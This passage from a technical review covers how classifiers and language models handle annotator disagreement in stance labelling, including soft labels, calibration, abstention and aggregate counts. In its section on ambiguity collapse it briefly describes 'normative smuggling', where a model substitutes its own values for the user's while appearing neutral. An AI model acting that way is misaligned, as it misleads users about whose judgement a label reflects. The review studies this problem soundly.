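The third measure is the strictest. Text by text, it showed that temperature scaling of RoBERTa's confidence reduced the number of texts with very large errors, but also the number with almost no error. To find out what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues built two imaginary classifiers, each from a random 20 of the 100 human votes on every text. The two had almost identical patterns of error, and RoBERTa's pattern was far from theirs both before and after scaling.

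Tao and colleagues accept the criticism but still use ECE, computing it against labels from randomly drawn annotators instead of majority labels. They argue that this measures the overconfidence a user would see when checking a prediction against one person's judgement.

This version of ECE still averages over groups of texts, so Tao and colleagues also report the Brier score and log loss against the annotator distribution. The measures can rank methods differently. For the DeBERTa model on ChaosNLI, a correction that adjusted confidence in the top label had the lowest ECE, at 2.15%. But its Brier score was 0.554, slightly worse than the 0.549 for ordinary temperature scaling with majority labels, so its probabilities were no closer to the annotators' on individual texts.

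Text-by-text measures are therefore better for checking whether a model can identify which texts divide people, but they can't recover a distinction that the annotators had no way to record. If annotators had to choose a side and split evenly on both the parent's post and the campaigner's, a 50/50 report would get a perfect score for each.

### Letting annotators mark every acceptable answer

Another approach is to let annotators give more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems, for example for toxicity. Developers choose such a "judge" by checking how well its ratings match people's. Rating indeterminacy is the researchers' term for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. A "response set" lets the rater mark all of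 these ratings instead of being forced to choose one.

Forced choices can make a good judge seem worse than it is, because people and models may tend to choose differently when two answers seem equally acceptable. The table shows how this could happen with stance, using invented figures for one group of posts.

| Rater | Only "favour" acceptable | Only "against" acceptable | Both acceptable | Choice when both are acceptable | "Favour" under forced choice |
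|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 25% | 40% | Each side half the time | 55% |
| Model A | 35% | 25% | 40% | Always "against" | 35% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% | 0% | Doesn't arise | 55% |

Model A's ratings of which answers are acceptable match people's, while Model B never rates both answers acceptable. But a developer who compared only the forced choices would pick Model B, because it chooses "favour" exactly as often as people do.

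Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, none of them about stance. In the worst case, the judge chosen by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains what good performance means for a judge in uses such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how common a property is. An agency that estimates public support from labelled comments is doing something similar to the second.

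For yes-or-no questions, the earlier version also describes a simpler fix, adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each rater still gives one answer, which records whether they accept yes, no or both.

For stance, however, both methods need careful wording. An annotator could mark both "favour" and "against" for the parent, because both are true, and for the campaigner, because either could be true. "Maybe" would also cover both cases. To separate them, the instructions would have to ask annotators to mark every view the author expresses and offer "cannot tell" as a separate answer.

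## How well do models learn from disagreement?

Fuller answers from annotators are useful only if a model can learn from them. Models trained on the spread of annotators' answers usually match that spread better than models trained on majority labels, and they seldom lose accuracy. Predicting which texts will divide people is much harder for them. Few experiments on this have used stance data.

### Training on soft labels

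To train a classifier on soft labels, researchers collect several labels for each text and divide the count for each option by the total. For the post about parking fees, the resulting target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Training then minimises the cross-entropy,

−Σ pₖ log fₖ

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose option k and fₖ is the classifier's probability for it. This is the average log loss over the ten annotators' labels, so it is lowest when the two sets of numbers match.

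Suppose the classifier starts at 50% favour, 30% against and 20% neither. Each training step changes each label's score according to the gap between pₖ and fₖ. With the soft label, the step raises the score for "favour", lowers the score for "neither" and leaves the score for "against" unchanged. With the majority label, the target is (1, 0, 0), so the step also lowers the score for "against", although three of the ten annotators chose it.

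### Which divergence keeps the minority readings

Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ pₖ log(pₖ/fₖ), known as the forward divergence. The reverse divergence swaps the two distributions, giving Σ fₖ log(fₖ/pₖ). The table compares them for the parking-fees post.

| Classifier's probabilities | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
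| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Infinite | 0.51 |
| 0, 1, 0 | Infinite | 1.20 |

The forward divergence weights each option by the share of annotators who chose it, so the penalty grows without limit as the classifier's probability for a minority reading approaches zero. The reverse divergence uses the classifier's probabilities as the weights instead, so an option to which the classifier assigns zero probability adds nothing to the total.

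Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, recommend the forward divergence for this reason. They also write that the reverse divergence is lowest at (1, 0, 0). The table shows that this is wrong for a classifier that can output any probabilities, but it is true for a model that must put all its probability on one option. The reverse divergence is then −log pₖ for the chosen option k, which is smallest for the most popular option. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper about generating video, proves a general version of this result.

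*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the data has two peaks but the model can produce only a single bell curve. Minimising the reverse divergence fits the curve to one peak, while minimising the forward divergence centres it between the two and widens it to cover both. On a scale from against to favour, that centre could be "neutral" even if hardly any annotators chose it. Minimising the forward divergence therefore preserves minority readings properly only if the model can represent them separately, as a classifier with a probability for each label can.

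### What soft labels improve

Singh and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on soft labels. They used ChaosNLI, POPQUORN (a dataset of politeness ratings) and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, selected to cover a wide range of disagreement. They left a large pretrained model unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it. They ran each experiment ten times. Each pair of figures in the table gives the majority-label result first.

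| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy | Forward divergence | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8%, 55.3% | 0.367, 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0%, 52.0% | 0.430, 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 50 | 78.5%, 78.1% | 0.596, 0.406 | 32% |

The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but its own results average about 20%, and only the photographs reached 32%. Accuracy improved on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

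The researchers also tested whether the classifiers were less certain about the items people disagreed on. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the classifier's probabilities and that of the annotators' answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. ChaosNLI may be a harsh test, because it has few easy items for comparison. On the photographs, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.49.

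*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that classifiers trained on soft labels matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, a loss that averages can hide. These classifiers also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. The researchers measured how reliably each classifier ranked contested comments above unanimous ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The soft-label classifiers beat a simple program based on word frequencies by only 0.01 to 0.08. Much of their improvement on contested comments may therefore come from being less confident in general.

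Soft labels may also help with indirect language. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, much as a tweet can oppose a law without mentioning it. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit cases, and majority voting tended to label them "none". A model trained on soft labels found 71% of these cases, while one trained on majority labels found 61%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gain to the soft labels.

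Shared tasks called Learning With Disagreements let researchers compare methods on the same data. The first, in 2021, had only one subjective task, judging humour in English. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) used only subjective tasks and scored systems by cross-entropy as well as F1. More than 130 groups registered and 30 submitted predictions. The third edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), broadened the range of tasks again but attracted fewer participants. Cross-entropy scores are hard to compare across datasets, because even a perfect system scores 0.90 on a text whose annotators split 60/30/10 and 0 on a unanimous one.

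### Soft labels for stance

Muscato and colleagues ran a direct test on stance, using web pages about controversial topics. Besides the three human labels for each page, they collected labels from three small language models (Llama 3, Mistral and Olmo) and trained a separate set of classifiers on the models' labels. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for majority labels first, then soft labels. F1 is out of 100, averaged over the four stance labels.

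| Source of labels | Classifier | F1 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | BERT-large | 33.8, 46.8 | 40%, 46% |
| People | RoBERTa-large | 57.2, 61.9 | 57%, 49% |
| Language models | BERT-large | 19.0, 19.1 | 61%, 30% |
| Language models | RoBERTa-large | 19.1, 19.1 | 60%, 30% |

With human labels, soft-label training raised F1 for both classifiers, although the test set was small. BERT became more confident with soft labels, perhaps because the version trained on majority labels had learned so little.

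The classifiers trained on the language models' labels seem to have learned almost nothing. Three of the four had an accuracy of 61.8%, slightly above the best result with human labels, but their average recall was exactly 25%, which is what a program would score if it gave every page the same one of the four labels. The soft-label versions had an average confidence of 30%, barely above the 25% of an even split. Low confidence therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned where people disagree.

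The language models were also a poor substitute for a varied group of people. All three gave the same label to only 11% of pages, and each model's share of "pro" labels ranged from 37% for Olmo to 69% for Mistral. A soft label made from their answers would partly reflect how often each model answers "pro".

How votes are converted into soft labels also matters. Muscato and colleagues used the softmax function, which is normally applied to a classifier's scores. In their example, two votes for "pro" and one for "neutral" become roughly 0.6 and 0.2, with 0.1 for each of the two options with no votes. Dividing each count by three would give 0.67, 0.33 and zero for the others. If all three votes went to one option, the same softmax calculation would give it only 0.87.

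### Correcting labels and softening them

Collecting more labels for a text can also correct a wrong label, so a soft-label model may do better just because its most likely label is now right. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated this effect from the benefit of learning from disagreement, using images of digits. Some were ordinary handwriting, and others were computer-generated blends of two digits, labelled by a model.

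The researchers recruited 480 people and collected about six annotations per image. They then trained three small neural networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels. The change in accuracy from original to new majority labels shows the effect of correction, and the change from majority to soft labels shows the effect of keeping the disagreement. The table gives the range of each change across the three networks, in percentage points.

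| Images | Effect of corrected labels | Further effect of soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Blended, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended, annotators divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the model-made labels produced most of the gain on blended images that people found clear, where many of those labels had been wrong. Soft labels usually produced most of the gain on images that divided people. They also reduced the divergence from the annotators' answers. For the most capable network, this divergence fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on handwritten images that divided people.

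This is good evidence that soft labels help in ways other than correcting mistakes, at least for digits. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same for natural language. A blurred digit is hard to label because it is hard to make out, but the parent's post about the congestion charge is easy to read and still hard to put under one label.

Their results also add to the doubts about labels made by models. People's majority label differed from the original for about a third of the blended images. Networks trained on the model-made labels learned them easily, but the networks' confidence barely correlated with people's uncertainty.

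### Making more of two or three annotators

Most stance datasets have only a few labels per text, which makes each soft label crude. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yorùbá, three people answered yes or no for each text, so the share of "yes" can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Chance errors in the soft labels are less of a problem for training than for testing, because cross-entropy averages over labels and the errors tend to cancel out across many similar texts. The gains with about seven labels on POPQUORN and six on the digits support this. But on a test with three labels per text, even a model that predicted the exact share of readers who would choose each option would lose marks.

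Researchers can get more information from each annotator by asking how sure they are and what their second choice is. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tried this with 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, labelled as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, hesitant or irrelevant. They converted each confidence rating, from 1 to 5, into a probability for the first choice. The remaining probability went to the second choice, or was spread evenly over the other labels if the annotator gave no second choice.

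Suppose one annotator is 70% sure that a tweet is pro-vaccine and picks "hesitant" as the second choice, while another is 85% sure that it is pro-vaccine and has no second choice. Averaging their judgments gives 77.5% pro-vaccine, 17.5% hesitant and 2.5% for each of the other labels. Majority voting would record only "pro-vaccine".

| Training labels | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 |
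| Vote weighted by confidence, one label kept | 73.1 | 0.198 |
| Soft label from confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 |
| Soft label from confidence and second choice | 74.5 | 0.106 |
| The same, adjusted for each annotator's reliability | 75.2 | 0.099 |

As with the blended digits, much of the gain in F1 came from choosing better single labels. Softening those labels mainly improved calibration. The details of the annotators' answers mattered, because the softened labels also did better than label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from every gold label and spreads it evenly. Smoothing gave an F1 of 68.8 and an ECE of 0.167 on this dataset.

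The researchers tested only on tweets whose annotators agreed and were confident, so the results show that soft labels can help a classifier with clear texts, but not that it recognises disputed ones. The second choices were also added later by different annotators, so they may not reflect what the original annotators would have said.

*SCRum-9* collects the same kinds of information for 7,516 replies to rumours in nine languages. Annotators label each reply as confirming, rejecting, questioning or only commenting on the rumour, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. If their confidence is 3 or below, they must give a second label or say they are too uncertain to pick one. Two people label each reply, and a third joins if they disagree. About 26% of the 18,280 annotations include a second label.

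Average agreement between annotators was 0.49 on first choices and 0.60 when the researchers included confidence and second choices. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because the measure, cosine similarity, is zero for two people who put all their weight on different labels but rises when they spread it. If each puts 70% on their own choice and 30% on the other's, it is 0.72. If each puts 70% on their own choice and spreads the rest evenly over the other three labels, it is 0.31, although neither has given the other's choice more weight than the remaining two labels.

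The researchers kept all of *SCRum-9* for testing and didn't train on its soft labels. Their code provides eight ways of combining the annotations, five of which produce soft labels, so others could use the dataset to test how much each kind of information helps.

### Whose disagreement does a soft label record?

Soft labels preserve careless answers along with considered ones. If 10% of annotators' answers are random clicks on one of three labels, a text that every careful reader would call "favour" gets an average target of about 93% "favour" and 3% for each of the other two labels. Majority voting would usually remove those errors.

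One defence is the reliability adjustment by Wu and colleagues, which gives less weight to annotators whose answers seldom match other people's at a given level of confidence. They acknowledge that it can fail when poor annotators agree with one another. It could also penalise a careful annotator who often notices a side of the author that others miss. On their second dataset, a set of false claims about COVID-19 sorted by topic, the adjustment lowered F1 from 71.1 to 70.4. Pavlovic and colleagues instead mixed in three images with known answers and excluded anyone who got one wrong. This catches inattention without treating disagreement on other images as a fault, provided the check images are clear.

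Hiring more people from the same group makes a soft label more precise but not more representative. The annotators for *SCRum-9* came from universities and research institutions in the researchers' network, with only three each for German and Russian. A model trained on those labels would learn how a few academics read rumours. For stance, annotators' politics may matter less than their familiarity with the subject or with online humour, since van der Velden and colleagues found that political distance from a party had little effect on how accurately people read its statements.

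Even a perfect soft label from representative annotators would describe readers' judgments, not the author's attitude. The digit study shows how a mixed attitude can disappear even when annotators can record it. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit, so they could accept two digits for one image. The researchers then scaled each person's answers to add up to 1 and averaged them.

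If researchers did the same for stance, and every annotator answered "yes" to both "favour" and "against" for the parent's post, its soft label would be 50/50. The campaigner's plea would get the same label if annotators split evenly over which side she was on. To distinguish the two posts, researchers would have to keep the answers separate and train a classifier to predict two independent probabilities, one for support and one for opposition, instead of probabilities that add up to 100%.

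### Rewarding a language model for stating a distribution

A language model can learn from annotator distributions by writing out its probabilities and receiving a reward for accurate ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, in four steps:

1. The model reads a text and writes a probability for each option.
2. It does this four times, with some random variation.
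3. The researchers score each answer by its Jensen–Shannon distance from the annotators' shares. The basic reward is 1 minus this distance, so a perfect match earns 1.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

For comparison, they trained another version with a reward equal to the probability it gave the majority label. On the parking-fees post, the two rewards are highest for different answers.

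| Stated probabilities | Reward for the majority label | Reward for matching annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0.51 |

The results on ChaosNLI fit this arithmetic.

| Training | Distance from annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority-label reward | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Distribution reward | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Distribution reward, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

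Rewarding the model for predicting the majority label made it more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the annotators'. Rewarding it for matching the annotators' distribution improved both accuracy and the match. The gains were smaller for emotions. On podcast clips, the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' was 0.640 without training, 0.580 with the majority-label reward and 0.544 with the full method.

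The last row of the table multiplies the reward by the entropy of the annotators' answers, to make disputed texts count for more. But the model's four answers to a text all get the same weight, and training then subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which almost entirely cancels the weight. The main exception is a text on which the annotators were unanimous. Its weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and on Reddit comments the unweighted version was closer to the annotators (0.449 compared with 0.465). The small improvement on ChaosNLI is therefore weak evidence for the weighting.

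One of their examples also shows that a model can become less certain and still favour the label that the fewest annotators chose. Annotators split 45% to 38% between "entailment" and "contradiction", with 17% for "neutral". Before training, the model put 100% on "contradiction". Afterwards, its output described several possible interpretations but gave the highest probability, 50%, to "neutral".

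### Teaching a model to explain its uncertainty

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 50% and 100%. The three tasks were to judge whether a text was sarcastic, whether its emotion was positive or negative, and whether it was offensive.

In the first phase, the model imitates worked answers. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in these answers after seeing the majority label and the annotators' split, and they cover both the evidence for the label and the reasons people might disagree. The more annotators disagree, the less weight training puts on the label and the more it puts on the explanation. In the researchers' settings, the label has a weight of 0.6 and the explanation 0.01 when annotators are unanimous. When they split 60/40, the weights are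 0.2 and 0.05. Learning to state the right confidence always has a weight of 1.

In the second phase, the model writes several answers to each text, and each answer gets a reward with two parts. The first is GPT-4o-mini's score for the explanation, judged against the reference. The second is 1 minus the gap between the model's probability for a label and the share of annotators who chose it. If 60% of annotators call a remark sarcastic, "sarcastic, 90%" gets 0.7 on the second part, while "not sarcastic, 55%" implies a 45% chance of sarcasm and gets 0.85. When annotators are closely split, a hesitant answer that sides with the minority can therefore get a higher reward than an overconfident one that sides with the majority.

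The table gives the average gap for the Qwen model, in percentage points.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | Also trained on explanations and confidence | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 21.6 | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Emotion | 24.6 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| Offensiveness | 19.6 | 17.3 | 16.0 |

Adding explanations and confidence to ordinary training produced most of the improvement but slightly lowered accuracy. The full method reduced the gap a little more and raised accuracy above that of the model trained on majority labels, from 84.4% to 85.6% for sarcasm.

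Lu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between this model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. This measure is easier to do well on than the one that gave 0.28 on ChaosNLI, because a model can raise it by choosing the right side on clear texts, even if it can't tell which texts are disputed.

Few stance datasets have many labels per text, so it would be especially useful if a model could learn about disagreement on one task and apply it to another. The researchers tested this without further training. A model trained on sarcasm had an average gap of 22.8 points on offensiveness, compared with 26.9 for the untrained model, but its correlation with the annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.53. For a model trained on offensiveness and applied to sarcasm, the gap fell from 42.3 to 26.5 points while the correlation hardly changed. Training on one task seems to have improved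 the models' average confidence on the other more than their ability to recognise divisive texts, so a stance model would probably still need disputed examples from its own subject.

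## When is a single reading the better answer?

Even a model that can report mixed attitudes shouldn't always do so. Someone who has to predict a vote, for instance, needs to know which side each voter will take.

### The case for committing

Many texts express a clear stance, and strong models identify it well. In the Chinese conversations tested by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 had an F1 score of 83 for "favour" and 79 for "against", compared with 59 for "neutral". It rarely mistook one side for the other. Labelling every remark "mixed" would have lost a lot of reliable information.

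An ambivalent author can also have a net stance. If the parent is going to vote to keep the charge, "favour" is the right forecast. Votes and purchases force people to choose, so one word can often describe what an author will do even when their feelings are mixed.

A model that always answered "mixed" would also be hard to fault, because most posts of any length contain some hint of a second side, but its answers would be uninformative. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that people who guess trade accuracy against informativity, which is how specific the guess is. In their example, a student called Latif must choose between four law schools, and past choices suggest a 38% chance of Yale, 30% of Harvard, 20% of Stanford and 12% of NYU. "Yale" is a reasonable guess even though it is probably wrong, whereas "one of those four" is certain to be right but tells nobody anything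 new.

The best guess also depends on the question. Suppose a post has a 45% chance of coming from a supporter, 30% from an opponent and 25% from someone ambivalent. "A supporter" is the best guess at which of the three the author is, but if the question is only whether the author is a supporter, the best guess is "no", which has a 55% chance of being right.

Some scoring rules make hedging pay. Suppose that confusing a supporter with an opponent costs 1 point, but any mistake involving "mixed" costs only half a point because the answer is half right. For a post with probabilities of 45% favour, 35% against and 20% mixed, the average costs are:

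| Answer | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Favour | 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Against | 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Mixed | 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 |

"Mixed" is the cheapest answer, although it is the least likely to be true.

Defaulting to a middle reading can also change what a study concludes. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which had the gold label "against". With a plain prompt, Zephyr gave that label to 27.9% of the tweets, and Mistral and Qwen each gave it to 43.9%. All three overused "none". Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's figure to 53.9%, while a prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%. The tweets come from the SemEval-2016 contest, whose organisers had already dropped those with low annotator agreement, so ambivalent authors probably don't explain much of the gap.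 The models are far weaker than current ones, so the study is better evidence of the errors hedging can cause than of how often models hedge now.

### Opposed emotions with an overall polarity

*Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) tests how well a single reading works when a text expresses conflicting emotions. It covers the overall positive or negative tone of tweets, not their stance, but the problem is similar. The tweets, in English, Arabic and Spanish, had labels for 11 emotions and separate ratings of overall tone.

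Their simplest method used only a tweet's emotion labels, not its words. It counted joy, love, optimism and trust as positive, and anger, disgust, fear, sadness and pessimism as negative. It ignored anticipation and surprise, and gave no answer if the two sides tied. On 1,681 test tweets with a clear polarity, it answered for 94.3% and was wrong on only 3.5% of those. This is a best case, because people supplied the emotion labels, and a model predicting them could make mistakes. Even so, one polarity is a fair summary of most such tweets.

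Another method learned from training data how often each emotion occurred with each polarity, averaged those frequencies across a tweet's emotions and always gave an answer. The table shows where it failed, with approximate counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Test tweets with a clear polarity | Tweets | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive and negative emotions | 152 | 51 | 33.6% |
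| All others | 1,529 | 42 | 2.7% |

Tweets with opposed emotions made up 9.0% of this group but 54.8% of the errors. A system could therefore flag many of its likely errors by checking whether a text's emotions conflict.

Opposed feelings are weak evidence that an author has no net stance, so a model shouldn't label every text that expresses them as mixed. Of the 246 tweets with opposed emotions in the whole test set, only 38.2% had the gold label "neutral or mixed", and the rest leaned one way overall. Among other tweets, 16.4% had that label. Öhman and Mohammad give the example "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home", which contains anger but may be positive on the whole.

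The 38.2% includes neutral tweets as well as mixed ones, so it doesn't estimate how many were mixed. Tweets labelled positive or negative could also be ambivalent. The dataset's labels came from dividing a single scale of tone into bands, so a tweet with strong joy and slightly stronger sadness could count as negative. The emotion labels also combined several annotators' answers, so one person might have seen the joy and another the anger. But individual readers do sometimes see both positive and negative emotions. In a separate dataset of Reddit comments that kept each person's answers, 16.3% of the judgements naming more than one emotion included both.

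Context often turns a mixed reading into a single one. Öhman and Mohammad had students judge 50 words, first alone and later in sentences, as positive, negative, both or neither. The instructions warned them not to choose "both" just because they were unsure. They chose it for 23.2% of words on their own and 8.9% in sentences. Students who had called a word "both" on its own did so again in a sentence only 13.9% of the time, and otherwise switched to positive and negative about equally often. The researchers picked most of the words because their associations were likely to shift, so these rates would be lower for ordinary vocabulary. Still, a reader who finds a short post mixed may only need to see the rest of the conversation to settle on a single reading.

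### What abstaining gains and costs

A simple rule shows when a model should commit. Suppose a right label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the likeliest label has probability p, committing costs 1 − p on average. That is less than c when

p > 1 − c

If a person can easily check a doubtful post, the penalty for abstaining might be 0.1, and the model should commit only above 90%. If the penalty is 0.3, the threshold is 70%, so a post with a 60% chance of "favour" should get no label. With two labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model should never abstain if the penalty for doing so is more than 0.5. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to C. K. Chow in 1957. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that leads to the same rule, with their threshold t equal to 1 − c, where c is the penalty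 for abstaining.

Öhman and Mohammad also tested a version of their learned method that could abstain. The table compares it with the version that always answered on all 2,076 test tweets, including those with neutral or mixed gold labels. The counts are again calculated from percentages.

| | Always answers | Can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets answered | 2,076 | 1,831 |
| Right | 1,588 | 1,492 |
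| Wrong | 488 | 339 |
| Error rate among answers | 23.5% | 18.5% |

Abstaining on 245 tweets removed 149 errors and 96 right answers. This was worthwhile if the penalty for each abstention was less than 149/245, or about 0.61, of the penalty for an error.

The method still gave a polarity to about 295 of the 395 neutral or mixed tweets, and these made up most of its remaining errors. It answered for only 15.4% of tweets with opposed emotions, and 55.3% of those answers were wrong. On these tweets, it also withheld about 84 answers that the other version had got right.

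Letting the methods answer "neutral or mixed" hardly helped. One used that label 30 times and another 114 times, and both had error rates of about 23%. These methods saw only the emotion labels, so a language model that reads the tweet might do better.

Chow's rule also works only if the list of options is right. If a classifier's only labels are "favour" and "against" and it gives the parent's post a 60% chance of "favour", it will abstain when the penalty for abstaining is 0.3, as if the post were unclear. If "mixed" is also an option and has a 90% probability, the classifier commits to "mixed" under the same rule, and that is still a single reading.

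### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that language models settle too many questions that people should keep open. They define ambiguity collapse as a model producing a single interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally debate and justify the term's meaning. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books depicting "sex acts". A yes or no answer about the Bible would hide that it is a borderline case.

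Several of the risks they describe could arise when a model labels authors. If it gives "favour" for the post about parking fees, the user may never learn that other careful readers would choose "against". If the only labels are "favour" and "against", the model has to put the parent's post under one of them, and nobody looking at the results can see that it didn't fit. When researchers reuse a model's labels as the correct answers for later work, the model's choices can become the standard readings.

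They also warn of "normative smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's values with its own while seeming neutral. A model would do this if it labelled the parent "favour" on the grounds that clean air matters more than one shop, a judgement the parent never made.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of these harms. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often the harms occur.

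They also discuss contested terms, such as "hate speech" or a "qualified" job candidate, rather than authors' attitudes. Their argument applies best to the post about parking fees, where the dispute is about what "favour" means. It applies badly to the campaigner who begged the neighbours to turn up, because she has a firm view and a model that picks the wrong side is mistaken. With the parent, a single reading risks leaving out half of what the author said, rather than a rival interpretation of it.

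Disagreement doesn't always mean that several readings are legitimate. Bryan Garner points out in *Ambiguity in Law*, a column for the ABA Journal, that disagreement alone doesn't make a legal text ambiguous, because lawyers and judges can be wrong. But persistent disagreement among careful readers is some evidence of ambiguity. Garner describes cases in which a trial court, an appeal court and the highest court each find a different meaning in the same sentence, and each calls its own reading unambiguous. A 60/40 split among annotators is a reason to reread the text before committing to a single reading.

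Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system in which a model judges a post under several paraphrases of the same content policy, and people review the post if the verdicts differ. A stance model could do the same with several definitions of "favour". The post about parking fees would probably get different labels, which would show that the definition needed work. They also suggest letting users switch between the model's best guess and a list of alternatives, so that the model can commit to one reading without hiding the others.

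### Counting opinions

Suppose a council collects 1,000 posts about the congestion charge, and a model gives each one a 60% chance of "favour" and a 40% chance of "against". If each post gets its most likely label, the count is 1,000 in favour and none against. If the probabilities are accurate, the expected number in favour is 1,000 × 0.6 = 600, so the count is about 400 too high even though each label was the best available guess.

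Adding up the probabilities avoids this error only if the 60% describes the authors. The table shows three situations that could produce the same probabilities.

| What the 60% reflects | Count of likeliest labels | Sum of probabilities | Authors' actual views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of authors who write such posts, 60% support the charge | 1,000 for | 600 for, 400 against | About 600 for, 400 against |
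| All the authors are ambivalent with no net stance, and 60% of annotators chose "favour" | 1,000 for | 600 for, 400 against | 1,000 ambivalent |
| All the authors are ambivalent but lean in favour, and 60% of annotators noticed | 1,000 for | 600 for, 400 against | 1,000 ambivalent, all with a net stance in favour |

If the authors have no net stance, both totals are wrong. If they all lean in favour, the cruder method happens to count the net stances correctly, but it still hides the ambivalence.

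Abstaining is a poor solution here. With a threshold of 70%, the model would label none of the 1,000 posts. Abstaining on only some posts can bias the result. For example, if 500 posts came from supporters and 500 from opponents, a model might be confident enough to label half of the supporters' posts but 80% of the opponents', perhaps because the opponents write more bluntly. It would then count 250 posts for and 400 against, and support would appear to be 38% instead of 50%.

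Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used classifiers to detect appeals to values such as security or achievement in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Counting a value as present when its probability passed 50% gave 39% too few mentions. Thresholds tuned for the best F1 score gave 28% too many. Thresholds set to match how often annotators had used each label in a separate sample gave a count within 1% of the true total, with the same F1 score.

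However, a correct total doesn't guarantee correct comparisons. When Yeste and Rosso averaged calibrated probabilities, the differences between manifestos and news looked smaller than they were. A council that compared drivers with cyclists could have the same problem. Correcting each group's estimate with some hand-labelled texts from that group worked best. In comparisons between languages, this correction detected 86% of the significant differences, while ordinary counts detected 49%.

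The corrections can be small. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used 1,000 hand-labelled tweets to correct a model's labels for 17.7 million. The estimated share of antagonising tweets fell from 34.2% to 32.7%, while the share containing criticism rose by 4.3 percentage points.

Single labels are good enough for some counts. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a language model labelled 798 Reddit posts about data centres, 246 as against, 96 as in favour and 456 as having no stance. The researchers concluded that opposition produced far more discussion than support did. The gap is so wide that a few misread posts wouldn't change that conclusion.

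### Summarising one person's letter

Classification errors can cancel out in a total, but an accurate total doesn't help a person whose letter was misclassified. In one of Kotte's results, Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, which was exactly the gold figure, even though it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

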